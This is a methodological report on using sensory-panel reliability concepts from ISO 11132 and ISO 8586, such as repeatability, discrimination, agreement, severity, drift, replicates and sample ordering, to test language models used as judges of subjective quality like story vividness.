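# Using sensory-panel reliability methods to check AI judges of subjective quality

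## Sensory panels and AI judges as measuring instruments

Sensory analysis is the branch of product science that measures what people perceive when they taste, smell, touch, look at or listen to something. It began with food, and the standards body ASTM International lists the flavor of toothpaste and the smell of deodorant among its later uses. Its main instrument is a panel, a small group of trained people whose scores serve as measurements. AI developers now use language models in a similar way, to score the quality of writing or images. Either kind of scorer can be inconsistent, harsh or insensitive to differences, and either can change over months. Sensory laboratories have long experience in telling these faults apart, while AI developers have less and have taken most of their methods from other fields.

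### The trained panel and its leader

The assessors on a descriptive panel score how strongly a product shows each attribute on an agreed list, such as how bitter, crisp or metallic it is. They do not rate how good the product is, and laboratories ask untrained consumers how much they like it. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* (Sipos, Nyitrai and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field's methods, notes that company decision makers mostly want to know which product is best, and that trained assessors cannot tell them.

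A panel leader recruits, trains and monitors the assessors. Sipos and colleagues cite a guideline of finding forty candidates and selecting twenty in order to have ten at each session. Training gives the group a shared vocabulary and a shared way of using the scale. In the European Sensory Network's interview *Efficient application of panel monitoring can improve the value* (2008), the sensory scientist Ciarán Forde attributes poor panel performance largely to poor agreement between assessors, for instance when they have not settled what a term means. The remedy is often a physical reference for the attribute causing trouble, plus feedback to the assessors who deviate from the group. Forde prefers to call these assessors "confused" rather than bad, and thinks that removing them usually wastes data the laboratory has paid for. *Sensory variation of landrace peas (Pisum sativum L.)*, however,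 reports dropping one panelist whose repeated scores did not match well enough.

Laboratories treat a sensory panel as an instrument because they report its scores as facts about the products, such as "this lager is more bitter than that one", rather than as the panelists' opinions. A chemist checks a pH meter against a solution of known acidity before reporting a measurement, and a panel leader should check the panel in a similar way. *Monitoring calibration of descriptive sensory panels using distance from target measurements* (2018) describes the people on a panel as "the detectors of the analytical instrument". *Sensory analysis* (ISO 11132, 2021) is based on the same premise and sets out how to test each assessor and the panel as a whole. However, Sipos and colleagues cite a review in which only 20% of the papers had used even one tool to measure panel performance.

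### The AI judge

An AI judge is a language model together with its prompt, its rubric and its settings. The rubric describes the attributes and what each point on the scale means. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) separates two forms of the task, in which the model either gives a single response a number or states a preference between two responses.

Among the settings, temperature matters most for what follows. A language model does not compute one score; it computes a weight z for every possible next piece of text, turns the weights into probabilities, and draws from them. The probability of answer k at temperature T is

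p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_m exp(z_m / T)

Suppose that at a temperature (T) of 1 a model gives a story a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. At T = 0.7 the chance of a 7 rises to 64%, and three separate calls might well return 7, 7 and 6. As T approaches zero the model returns 7 almost every time, although the story is just as borderline. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran essay-scoring judges at 0.7, partly to measure the scatter between calls. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, set the temperature to zero and varied the wording of the prompt instead.

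What counts as a different judge is a matter of convention. Choi and colleagues treat a typo, an added line break or a swapped synonym as noise around a single judge, and a restructured prompt as a new instrument. A stricter convention, under which any change to the model, prompt, rubric or settings makes a different judge, is safer for keeping records, and their own results are a reason to prefer it. They accept a value of at most 0.10 on their index of prompt consistency, but judges of generated images scored between 0.16 and 1.32 after only trivial edits.

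### The same table of scores

Put a tasting panel and a set of AI judges side by side and the data have the same shape. Each row is one score, which one scorer gave to one item for one attribute on one occasion. These rows are invented:

| Assessor or judge | Item | Attribute | Replicate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 3 | Lager B | Bitterness | 1 | 6 |
| Assessor 3 | Lager B | Bitterness | 2 | 5 |
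| Judge 2 | Story 14 | Vividness of imagery | 1 | 7 |
| Judge 2 | Story 14 | Vividness of imagery | 2 | 7 |

A replicate is a repeated score of the same item by the same assessor or judge under the same conditions. For an AI judge, that means a new call with nothing changed. Sunkavalli's Portuguese data cross 12 judges with 977 essays, five competencies and three replicates, which makes 175,860 scores. ISO advises panel leaders to limit the number of samples in a session because assessors tire, whereas, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out, adding items or replicates with a language model only takes more calls.

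Most of the properties that a panel leader checks come from different comparisons within this table. Repeatability is how closely a scorer's replicate scores match for the same item and attribute. Discrimination is how much a scorer's averages differ between items, relative to the scatter of the replicates. Agreement is how similar one scorer's pattern across the items is to another's. Severity is how a scorer's overall level compares with a reference or with everyone else's. Reproducibility and drift also need a column for the session or date, which is easy to leave out and impossible to reconstruct later.

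AI evaluations tend to skip the replicate column. *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a 2026 paper on benchmark size, says that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". If a judge gives one story an oddly low score and nobody repeats the rating, there is no way to tell whether the score reflects a consistent quirk of that judge or chance variation.

Judges that compare two outputs fit the table less well because each answer is about a pair of items. ISO 11132 covers panels that score the strength of attributes, and it refers to other methods for panels that test for differences, which are the sensory counterpart of these judges.

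### Six properties, and how each can fail alone

The definitions below paraphrase ISO 11132. The standard's term for severity is "assessor bias". The right-hand column extends the definitions to AI judges, which ISO has not done.

| Property | Definition | In a tasting | In scoring short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same assessor or panel, under the same conditions, gives the same products matching scores | An assessor gives one lager a 6 for bitterness on two blind servings | A judge gives one story a 7 for vividness on three separate calls |
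| Discrimination | Scores show significant differences among products | The hoppier beer reliably scores higher | The vividly written story reliably scores above the flat one |
| Agreement | Different assessors or panels show the same differences between products | All assessors find lager C more bitter than B, and by about as much | Two judges place the same five stories in the same order, similarly spaced |
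| Severity | Scores sit consistently above or below the true score or, where nobody knows it, the panel mean | One assessor is a point under the panel on every beer | One judge is two points under the others on every story |
| Reproducibility | Scores of the same products match across different conditions, assessors or panels | A second laboratory's panel gives the beers the same bitterness | A second set of judges gives the stories the same scores |
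| Drift | Over time, a panel moves the place on the scale where it puts a constant reference product | The reference lager scores 5 in January and 6 in June | An unchanged story scores 7 in March and 6 in September |

None of these properties guarantees another, so a single reliability figure is a poor summary. A panel's averages can be informative even when its repeatability is poor. In its first evaluation, the pea panel told its samples apart on nutty taste but repeated its scores for that attribute poorly. A judge that gives every story a 7 has perfect repeatability but does not discriminate between stories. If the other judges also average 7, that judge will not look severe either.

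Two judges who are each steady and sensitive and have the same average can still disagree if one responds to imagery and the other to sentence length. A difference in severity does not change the order, spacing or repeatability of a judge's scores, so a correlation cannot detect it. Sunkavalli's judges differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, while their correlations with human scores all fell between .47 and .56. A panel that passes every test in its own laboratory can still fail on reproducibility, because a second panel may have learned the scale from different examples.

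Drift is the hardest of these to detect. If all the assessors' scores rise together over time, the assessors still repeat their scores within a session, distinguish between the products and agree with each other. None of them looks severe either, because severity is measured against the panel mean, which has risen too. Only rescoring a product that has stayed the same can reveal the drift.

ISO 11132 defines reproducibility, but the 2021 edition dropped the procedures for measuring it and declared them out of scope. Vocabulary outside the standard is also loose. Forde and *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives* both use "reproducibility" for consistency across the members of one panel, which ISO calls agreement.

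### Who has carried the method elsewhere

Panel methods from food research have been used for some time in other fields, including sound. Berget, Bech and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sound quality perception of loudspeakers evaluated by different sensory descriptive methods* that compressed formats such as mp3 created a need for listening tests that could detect very small differences, and that descriptive analysis from food research strongly influenced the tests that followed. In their loudspeaker data, 14 trained assessors rated 25 combinations of loudspeaker and music track twice on six attributes, including bass depth, brilliance and width. A separate group of 99 untrained listeners gave the liking scores.

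Audio researchers also borrowed sensory science's checks on assessors. Lorho, Le Ray and Zacharov (2010) devised eGauge, a method for grading listeners, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for broadcasting, adopted a revised version in *Methods for Assessor Screening* (2014). The method gives each listener a discrimination score, which is the variance between their ratings of different sounds divided by the variance among their repeated ratings of the same sound. It also scores reliability (ISO's repeatability) and agreement with the panel. To set a pass mark, the software shuffles the labels of the systems under test 150 times per assessor and calculates the scores random ratings would get. A listener who falls below that mark on either discrimination or reliability needs training, and their data are left out of the analysis. The ITU report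 takes its categories of assessor from an ISO sensory standard and some of its statistics from a food-science journal. *Assessor Selection Process for Perceptual Quality Evaluation of 360 Audiovisual Content*, by Fela, Zacharov and Forchhammer, has since extended such screening to 360-degree video with surround sound.

Audio engineers adopted the statistics of sensory panels almost unchanged, but they needed a new vocabulary. A later ITU document describes how to build word lists, or "sound wheels", for trained listeners from scratch. The adaptation to sound is encouraging for anyone who wants to score prose or images this way. It is weaker evidence that the methods suit AI judges, because audio engineers still used people as the measuring instrument.

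Sensory researchers have tried using language models as tasters. *FoodSense* (2026) includes a prompt that casts a model as a trained sensory analyst and asks it to rate taste, smell, texture and sound from a photograph of food. In *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies*, the chatbot assessed hypothetical recipes and gave mostly positive assessments of all of them, including those with worm meal and fish oil. Both papers use the model as an assessor, but testing it the way a panel leader would test an assessor is a further step.

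Most people who test AI judges in that spirit come from education and psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing. Sunkavalli's study is the closest to a panel audit. It uses several judges, repeated scores and defined attributes, and it tests separately for severity, stability and change between model versions. Its tools come from a century of research on human essay markers. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares two human markers with seven AI ones, using a method that divides the variation in scores among writers, tasks and raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement, a family of models with a term for severity, to hate speech labels. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) draw on engineering in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, adapting the repeatability and reproducibility studies that manufacturers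 run on gauges.

None of these is based on a sensory standard, and no published study appears to apply ISO 11132 by name to AI judges, though the literature is growing fast and one may exist. Without a common vocabulary, one judge's consistency with itself can be reported as agreement between judges. *Are LLMs better expert judges?* treats repeated queries to one model as a "panel" of experts and reports near-perfect agreement within several such panels. By ISO's definitions that is repeatability, since one judge is answering many times. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, runs a single judge ten times on each sampled case to measure stability and compares different judge models in a separate exercise.

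The methods for checking human panels are better established than those for checking AI judges. The definitions and tests are established practice for tasting panels, which have an international standard, and nearly so for listening panels. Having each AI judge score every item several times, then separating the sources of variation, is a research method with a growing record, mainly in essay scoring. This report proposes a step-by-step mapping between the two, in which scored examples in a prompt can serve as reference samples, rewriting a rubric is a form of retraining, and swapping out a model resembles replacing an assessor. Because ISO wrote its standard for panels of people, each of these pairings needs its own evidence.

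## Defining the attribute and training the panel

Before training a panel or writing a prompt, researchers have to decide what the scores will measure. Sensory laboratories have trained assessors rate the strength of an attribute and untrained consumers rate how much they like the product. Asking an AI judge to rate "quality" combines these two tasks.

### Description and liking

Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, give the usual reasons for this division. Training teaches assessors to set aside their own preferences and apply specific criteria, so they no longer react to a product as an ordinary buyer would. A panel of about ten people is also too small to represent a market. To measure consumers' liking, many laboratories use the nine-point hedonic scale, which runs from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". The scale dates from the early 1950s,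 according to the American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 8586:2023*.

A trained panel cannot say which product is best, so Sipos and colleagues suggest finding relevant attributes that the panel can measure, then running a consumer test before the product goes on sale. Researchers do not always keep these roles separate. In *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science*, Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) found that 15% of 174 papers using trained panels included hedonic tests, which measure liking.

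Suppose a developer asks an AI judge to rate the quality of a short story from 1 to 10 and gets a 7. The story might have vivid imagery and a broken plot, or it might be competent throughout and dull. The developer can't tell which, because the request left the model to choose, score and weight the attributes. A better request names the attributes, such as vividness of imagery, complexity of plot and coherence, and asks for a score on each, possibly in separate calls because a general impression can carry over from one score to the next. These scores don't show how much readers care about each attribute. Readers differ on that, and the only way to find out is to ask a good number of them, as Berget and colleagues did with their untrained listeners.

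Even a rubric that names its attribute can confuse how much of the attribute a text has with how good the text is. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reproduces such a rubric from a dataset of human ratings of machine-written stories. Raters score complexity on a scale "from 1 (worst) to 5 (best)", although a simple story can be better than a complex one. A rater who dislikes elaborate plots has to decide whether to give such a story a high score for being complex or a low score for being worse.

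Ares and Varela think the field distinguishes too sharply between trained and consumer panels. They cite a study of vanilla milk desserts in which most consumers could not use an intensity scale to show differences in texture, yet the consumers' average scores distinguished the same desserts as a trained panel's did. They also argue that trained assessors are not really instruments, because their answers depend on context as well as on the product. Their objection is about who can describe a product, and it does not affect the distinction between describing a product and liking it.

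### How far untrained people agree

*TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how informative one untrained taster's opinion is. It uses more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods, including burgers, milks and cheeses. Each product received at least 100 ratings from untrained consumers. The benchmark concerns how similar each food is to the animal product it imitates, so it does not measure liking directly.

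Thomas and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of .077. This statistic compares the disagreement between people who rated the same item with the disagreement that would arise if the ratings had nothing to do with the items:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At .077, the disagreement between people who ate the same vegan sausage was about 92% of what would be expected by chance.

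The panel's average is far steadier. If one half of the tasters ranks the products and the other half ranks them again, the split-half reliability is .825. The two figures are compatible because individual differences partly cancel in an average. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychometrics gives the reliability of the mean of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

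With r = .077 and k = 50 (half of a hundred tasters), R is .81. This is only a rough check, since alpha and split-half reliability are different statistics, but it shows how a crowd's combined ratings can be fairly consistent even when its members' individual ratings are not.

Alpha may be low because some tasters use a wider range of the scale than others, because some products are nearly alike, or because people really perceive or value different things. Only the last is a difference in taste. Thomas and colleagues also measured how often one taster put a pair of products in the same order as the rest of the panel. The median taster did so 65% of the time, and a quarter of tasters did no better than chance. A panel of three reached 68.5%, and a panel of five reached 72.5%.

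The best computer model reached 66.1% on the same pairs, using ingredient lists, nutrition labels and photographs. It was about as good as the typical taster at predicting the average, which is useful for screening recipes. But an average can hide disagreement. If half the readers of a story love its dense prose and half cannot stand it, the mean is a middling score that no reader would have given, and a judge that predicts it perfectly still misses the more interesting fact that readers are divided. Developers measuring liking should therefore report how widely people's scores vary, while those measuring a describable attribute can try to reduce the variation by training the panel.

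### Selecting and training people

ISO has a separate standard, ISO 8586, for selecting and training assessors. The current edition, published in April 2023, dropped monitoring because ISO 11132 already covers it. The steps, in order, are recruitment, screening, general exercises, training on the specific product and method, practice, and a check that the training has worked.

The guideline of forty candidates for ten seats predates the 2023 edition, and Sipos and colleagues note that industrial firms often find such numbers impossible. Meier, Bongartz and colleagues (2020), in *Practice guide for sensory panel training Part 3*, recommend screening two to three times as many people as the panel requires. Maraval, Forestier-Chiron and Bugaud (2018), in *RTBfoods Sensory Analysis Manual*, consider one and a half times enough. Their manual is for teams that test root, tuber and banana crops,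 and it shows concretely what each step involves.

Screening is meant to find people who cannot perceive what the panel will score. In one of the manual's tests, a candidate tastes twelve glasses: two each of weak acidic, bitter, salty, sweet and astringent solutions, and two of plain water. Anyone who misidentifies six or more must leave. In another test, the candidate tastes ten glasses of gradually increasing strength and marks how intense each one is. One concentration appears twice and one glass holds only water, so a candidate who marks every glass higher than the last will make errors. Candidates also take a triangle test, in which they have to pick the odd sample out of three, two of which are identical.

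The panel then builds a vocabulary. Each assessor tastes three to five contrasting products and writes down words to describe them. The group merges synonyms and opposites and removes terms that are irrelevant or that express liking ("delicious") or quantity. It keeps words that more than 70% of the panel endorses, up to a maximum of twenty words. Each remaining attribute gets a definition and an assessment procedure.

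The manual next has assessors taste three or four reference products to learn where the ends of the 0–10 scale lie. They score these products together, then individually, and the leader discusses the results with anyone whose scores are far from the others'. Finally, the panel does the same tasting twice as a qualifying test. An assessor counts as repeatable if their two scores for a product differ by no more than two points. The leader also checks whether assessors agree with each other and can tell the products apart.

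Djekic and colleagues report that recommended training times range from 10 hours to over 100. They add that the panel's performance should determine how long to train, which is sensible but hard to check, because more than 80% of the studies they reviewed did not report the length of training. Only about 12% of the studies had validated their training.

The evidence on training is mixed. Ares and Varela list studies in which it made assessors better at telling products apart and others in which it had no effect. The biggest gains tend to come in the first few sessions, and they carry over poorly to products that the panel has not trained on. Two comparisons of working panels also suggest that experience with the specific product matters. Elgaard, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of beer sensory panels*, found that newly trained beer enthusiasts performed more like a professional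 beer panel than an established general-purpose panel did. *Effect of product knowledge on profiling performance comparing various sensory laboratories* compared five panels and found that knowing the specific product from quality control work helped assessors tell products apart more than experience with a large variety of products did.

### Feedback, and where its targets come from

Panel leaders traditionally give feedback after a session. The Canadian company Compusense developed an alternative called the feedback calibration method. For each product and attribute, the leader sets a target score with an acceptable range around it. As soon as an assessor scores a sample, the screen shows whether the score fell inside the range and, if not, how far off it was.

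*Feedback calibration* (Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve, 2007) compared immediate on-screen feedback with ordinary debriefing. An experienced panel first profiled 20 red wines to provide the targets. Sixteen novices trained together for ten two-hour sessions and were then randomly divided into two panels. One panel received a debriefing at the end of each session, and the other received only the immediate on-screen feedback. Over three weeks, both panels moved closer to the targets at similar rates.

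This is a respectable result for a method that needs less from the panel leader, but it does not show faster learning. In their slides on the study, *Feedback Calibration* (2018), Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve nonetheless conclude that "Training times can be cut significantly". Two of the three worked for Compusense. An earlier experiment by Schlich, Findlay and colleagues (2006), *Use of feedback calibration to reduce the training time for wine panels*, gives better support for that claim. An untrained panel became proficient in nine sessions, or 22.5 hours, which they count as a saving of 49%. However, the conventionally trained panel was a red wine panel and the new one scored white wines, so the feedback method was not the only difference.

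A small trial with vodka tasters also found little difference in final accuracy. Gill, Mclean and colleagues (2015), in *Immediate feedback training for difference from control panels*, gave one group immediate feedback and emailed the other group its scores and the targets after each of six training days. The groups started with similar accuracy, but the immediate-feedback group performed more consistently during training, and its members felt more confident.

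The source of the targets may matter more than the timing. In *A Comparison of Two Sensory Panels Trained with Different Feedback Calibration Range*, Elgaard, Mielby and colleagues (2019) trained two beer panels for nine hours each. One panel trained with targets set by an expert panel, while the other used its own average from the previous session as the next target. In the final tasting, the panel that used its own averages repeated its scores more closely, and the two panels were about equally good at telling the beers apart.

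The self-calibrated panel looks better on those figures, but it settled on the wrong value for some attributes. For the malty flavor of Carlsberg, the experts' target was 60 on a 100-point scale, and the self-calibrated panel converged on 30 to 35. More of the same feedback would have kept it there, because people who train toward their own average learn to agree with one another whether or not the average is right. One panel trained in the morning and the other in the afternoon, which may have affected the scores, but the problem with self-calibration does not depend on that difference.

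### The same steps for a judge

Each step has a rough counterpart for an AI judge.

| Training a panel | Preparing a judge | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Screen candidates | Try several models on the same human-scored items | Trying another model is quick, but every new version needs its own trial |
| Agree on a vocabulary | Write the rubric | Assessors settle definitions by discussing samples; a developer usually writes them alone |
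| Taste reference samples | Put scored examples in the prompt | Assessors can remember the samples; the prompt must contain the examples every time |
| Practice with feedback | Revise the rubric, or fine-tune the model | The developer makes the change, between calls |
| Pass a qualifying test | Score held-out items before use | The items must be new to the rubric and examples as well as to the model |

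Zhang and colleagues tested two of these steps, rubric revision and fine-tuning, on eight scoring tasks covering stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot responses. They noted that a new human annotator usually gets a rubric, some scored examples and an explanation of each score, but that datasets almost never record the explanations, so they had a language model write them. For every item, the model wrote sixteen separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a score, and the researchers kept the first one whose score matched the human's.

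To revise a rubric, the researchers had a model summarize the surviving explanations into a step-by-step procedure. They also collected typical criticisms at each score level and had a model add these to that level's description. The original rubric for complexity described a 2 as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The revised one describes those few elements as "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected". For one story that people had rated 2, Anthropic's Claude first gave a 1 and a DeepSeek model gave a 3. With the revised rubric, both gave a 2.

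The main measure of agreement with people was Kendall's tau, which, leaving ties aside, is the share of item pairs that the judge and humans order the same way minus the share they order differently. Across four large models and eight tasks, the revised rubric raised average tau from .316 to .361, which means the share of pairs ordered the same way rose from about 66% to about 68%. The gain was statistically significant on three of the eight tasks. A second set of explanations, from a different model, raised tau less, to .341.

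Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task, which changes its internal weights. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on the human scores and the explanations, and raised its average tau from .197 to .281. When they fine-tuned the same model on the scores alone, tau was .191, slightly worse than with no fine-tuning. Human data can also help without any change to the judge. Thomas and colleagues combined the answers of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a statistical model fitted to the tasters' rankings, and accuracy rose from 65.4% to 68.3%, though the margins of error overlap.

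The choice of model made a larger difference than either kind of training in Zhang and colleagues' results. With the original rubrics, the four large models averaged .316, which was higher than the small model's score after fine-tuning. But the small model did better on the fluency of news summaries, scoring .275 before any fine-tuning, while the large ones averaged .142. This is a good reason to screen models separately on each attribute, as a laboratory screens people for taste and smell. All of these models date from 2025 or before, so the method of comparison is more useful now than the ranking.

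Which part of a rubric to revise depends on what is wrong with it. For the correctness of chatbot responses, adding a procedure raised tau from .354 to .374, while better descriptions of the score levels added almost nothing. For the factual consistency of news summaries, better descriptions raised tau, while adding a procedure made almost no difference.

### What the better match consists of

These gains warrant caution because the explanations are a model's reconstructions of human reasoning, and the filter on them is weak. On a five-point scale, a model picking scores at random would match the human's score at least once in sixteen tries 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a matching score does not guarantee matching reasons. They claim only that the explanations are useful, and the results support that.

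The human scores also understated how much people disagreed. For the stories, summaries and translations, the researchers dropped every item whose human scores had a standard deviation above 1.0 and took the median score for each remaining item. This is reasonable for a defined attribute, where a wide spread suggests that someone has misunderstood the definition. But for something close to liking, it removes the disagreement that a developer might most want to know about.

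Revising a rubric can also change which attribute it measures. The new top score for complexity requires a story to combine its many layers in a "cohesive and interconnected way", so an elaborate but chaotic story that could have earned a 5 before should no longer get one. If the original raters also marked chaotic stories down, the judge will match them better, but partly because the rubric now measures coherence as well as complexity. Maraval and colleagues' manual asks for one-dimensional descriptors, so a panel leader following it would probably split this definition in two.

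Engagement, meaning how far a story involves the reader emotionally, gave the oddest results. It is the closest of the eight attributes to liking. Fine-tuning cut the small model's tau from .275 to .048 with one set of explanations and to .179 with the other. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model had too few good examples to learn from. It may also be that people find stories engaging for reasons too varied to form one pattern, though revising the rubric raised the large models' tau for engagement from .303 to .380.

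As the large models came closer to people on engagement, they agreed less with each other, and their intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement, fell from .883 to .810. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old rubric had produced a shared bias. The self-calibrated beer panel had a similar problem, since its scores were consistent but centered on a wrong value. A developer who keeps rewriting a rubric until several judges agree, without checking against human scores, is repeating that panel's training method.

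Scored examples in the prompt are the closest equivalent of reference samples. Zhang and colleagues' experiment does not show how much they help, because the revised rubrics contained typical criticisms instead of whole scored stories. Elgaard and colleagues gave their sensory panel reference beers for the lowest and highest intensity of each attribute, and a prompt could likewise include a flat story and a vivid one with their human scores. It would be wise to vary other features independently of vividness, because if the vivid example is also the longer one, the judge may end up scoring length.

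The qualifying test should use items that played no part in writing the rubric or choosing the examples. In *Suspending continual feedback and its effect on panel performance*, Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve (2003) had novices score five unfamiliar wines without feedback on the days after certain training sessions. The items should also be of the kind the judge will score in use, because human training carries over poorly to new products. For the pass mark, Thomas and colleagues' approach is a fair start. They place a model between the typical individual's match with the panel and the panel's own reliability, which is more informative than asking for perfect agreement with a noisy average.

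### No memory between calls

Prompting a judge differs most clearly from training an assessor in that the judge keeps no memory between calls. An assessor who learns on Monday that a 6 was too high for the reference lager can use that knowledge on Tuesday. A prompted judge starts each call with the same weights and whatever text the developer sends, so a correction made in one call has no effect on the next unless the developer includes it in the new prompt. The wine and vodka experiments on immediate and delayed feedback therefore have no direct counterpart for prompted judges.

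The rubric and examples in an AI judge's prompt are better thought of as part of the instrument than as training. A developer who shortens the prompt or drops an example has a different judge, which has not passed the qualifying test. ISO 8586 has clauses on motivation, maintaining skills and retraining for human assessors, but a judge with a fixed model and prompt does not need practice to maintain its skills.

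Fine-tuning is an exception because it stores what the model has learned in its weights, which persist from call to call. But the developer has to repeat the work for each new model. A rubric is easier to carry over. The revised rubrics in Zhang and colleagues' study improved the average match with people across models from four companies, although each model would still need its own qualifying test.

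## Designing a performance test

In a performance test, a panel leader gives assessors samples to learn about the assessors rather than the samples. The qualifying test at the end of training is one example. Few published studies mention such tests. The 20% figure given earlier for papers that measured panel performance comes from Djekic and colleagues, who searched 16 food science journals. They left out the two journals that specialize in sensory analysis, where papers describe their methods better, so the figure represents food scientists who use panels better than it represents sensory specialists.

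### Dedicated tests and routine data

ISO 11132 describes two ways to measure a panel's performance. In a dedicated procedure, the panel leader runs sessions purely to test the panel, using samples that should differ. In ongoing monitoring, the leader analyzes scores from the panel's ordinary work. ISO prefers the dedicated procedure for certifying assessors and for confirming that training has worked, and advises repeating it periodically to renew certification.

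Checking assessors on routine data requires no extra tasting, but nobody knows in advance which products ought to differ. If assessors contradict each other about the bitterness of four lagers, they may be poor judges of bitterness, or the lagers may be equally bitter. ISO therefore recommends checking individual assessors only on attributes for which the panel as a whole found significant differences. But if the whole panel has lost its sensitivity to a metallic taste, this rule excludes that attribute from the check. To catch such losses, the standard recommends occasionally testing the panel on products that differ more.

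An AI judge needs a dedicated test before its first use and after any change that makes it a different judge. Its routine scores usually lack replicates, but a developer can draw a random sample of items and have the judge score them again. *MÖVE* did roughly this in its stability check, with 200 cases per task. The uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other. Random samples of routine work are less useful for detecting slow change, which calls for a fixed anchor set.

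### Choosing the items

ISO asks for samples that resemble the panel's usual products and span the same range of intensities. For each attribute, at least two of the samples should differ significantly. Meier and colleagues add that the differences should be neither too small nor too large. Otherwise a mediocre assessor can pass because the differences are obvious, or a good one can fail because nobody could detect them.

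Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with AI judges in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They wrote ten tasks, each with five required elements, and had three judges compare answers that contained different numbers of them. When the answers were five elements apart, all three judges chose the more complete one every time, so a test made up of such easy pairs would have rated them as equals. When the answers were one element apart, one judge was still always right, another was right 94% of the time and the third only 61%.

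A developer can make sure that two samples differ by altering one of them. Meier and colleagues suggest "spiking" a product, for instance by adding extra vanilla aroma to a dessert. A developer can do the same to a text by removing the imagery from a vivid passage. Such changes can affect other attributes too. In their example, an assessor noticed the salt added to a tomato juice but also scored its fruitiness differently. Cutting imagery shortens a passage, so the developer should restore the length with plainer words. Usami and colleagues kept the length of the longer answer in each pair within about 7% of the shorter one's.

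ISO gives three or four samples as an example, but warns that with fewer than six, an assessor's scores can have a correlation of up to 0.7 with the panel's by chance. If both sets of scores were random and normally distributed, a correlation above 0.7 would occur about 15% of the time with four samples, 6% with six, and less than 0.1% with twenty. An AI judge does not tire, so there is little reason to use only four samples.

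### How many replicates

ISO suggests two or three replicates, with the same number for every sample. The studies that Djekic and colleagues reviewed averaged 2.7, though almost a quarter gave no number. The review also describes a dispute in which Meyners, Carr and Hasted argued that one tasting is often enough for a trained panel, and critics replied that this reduces statistical power and leaves no way to check the panelists. A performance test needs at least two tastings, even though one may well be enough to estimate a product's average profile.

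Suppose a judge scores n items r times each. The scatter of its replicates then rests on ν = n(r − 1) independent comparisons, and if the scatter is roughly normal, the relative error in its estimated standard deviation is about

1 / √(2ν)

Six items scored twice give ν = 6 and an error of about 29%. Fifty items scored twice reduce the error to 10%. Six items scored nine times would give a similar error with about half as many calls, but the result would describe only those six items.

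An experiment on prior scores by Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had this limit. They collected 185,271 valid scores, but on only 20 texts, and they rightly based their margins of error on the number of texts. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that going from three runs to five made no significant difference to its estimate of a judge's agreement with itself. Once a developer has two or three replicates per item, extra calls are usually better used on more items.

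The developer needs to include replicates because a model may not give the same answer the same score each time. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the most reliable judge in *Rating Roulette* gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found more consistent scoring when two small models each scored 300 answers three times from 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other for 92%.

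### Hidden duplicates

Assessors who recognize a sample may repeat their earlier score, so panel leaders conceal which samples are duplicates. Meier and colleagues describe a session with five glasses of tomato juice, two of which held the same juice. One assessor scored those two glasses almost identically, while another scored them very differently.

Duplicates are easy to hide from an AI judge if the developer sends each item in a separate call, because the judge has no memory of earlier calls. If the developer puts many items into one prompt, the judge can see both copies and match their scores.

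For a judge that compares two outputs, another kind of duplicate is a pair of identical texts, for which the only correct answer is a tie. This tests whether the judge reports differences that don't exist, which repeating an ordinary comparison would not reveal. Usami and colleagues tried it on 102 tasks. Two models called a tie every time under both of the rubrics they used, but another model, under one of its rubrics, twice preferred one of the identical answers.

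### The order of the samples

A very bitter lager can make the next one seem mild. When panel leaders expect such a carry-over effect, ISO recommends a Williams Latin square. For four assessors and four lagers, it looks like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Assessor 2 | B | D | A | C |
| Assessor 3 | C | A | D | B |
| Assessor 4 | D | C | B | A |

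Each lager appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. In the standard's second session, every assessor moves to the next assessor's order. The square does not balance effects that last more than one sample.

Suppose drinking lager C makes the next lager taste one point less bitter. Assessor 1 then scores D a point too low, assessor 3 scores A a point too low, and assessor 4 scores B a point too low. Assessor 2 drinks C last and is unaffected. The panel's averages for A, B and D all fall by a quarter of a point, so the comparison among those three remains fair. But the assessors now appear to disagree, although each has accurately reported what they tasted.

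ISO's alternative is a same-order design, in which everyone tastes A, B, C and D in that order. Lager D now loses a full point in the panel's average, so the average is a poor measure of that lager. But the assessors have all done the same task, so differences between their scores come from the assessors themselves. The same-order design is therefore better for comparing assessors, while the Williams square is better for measuring products.

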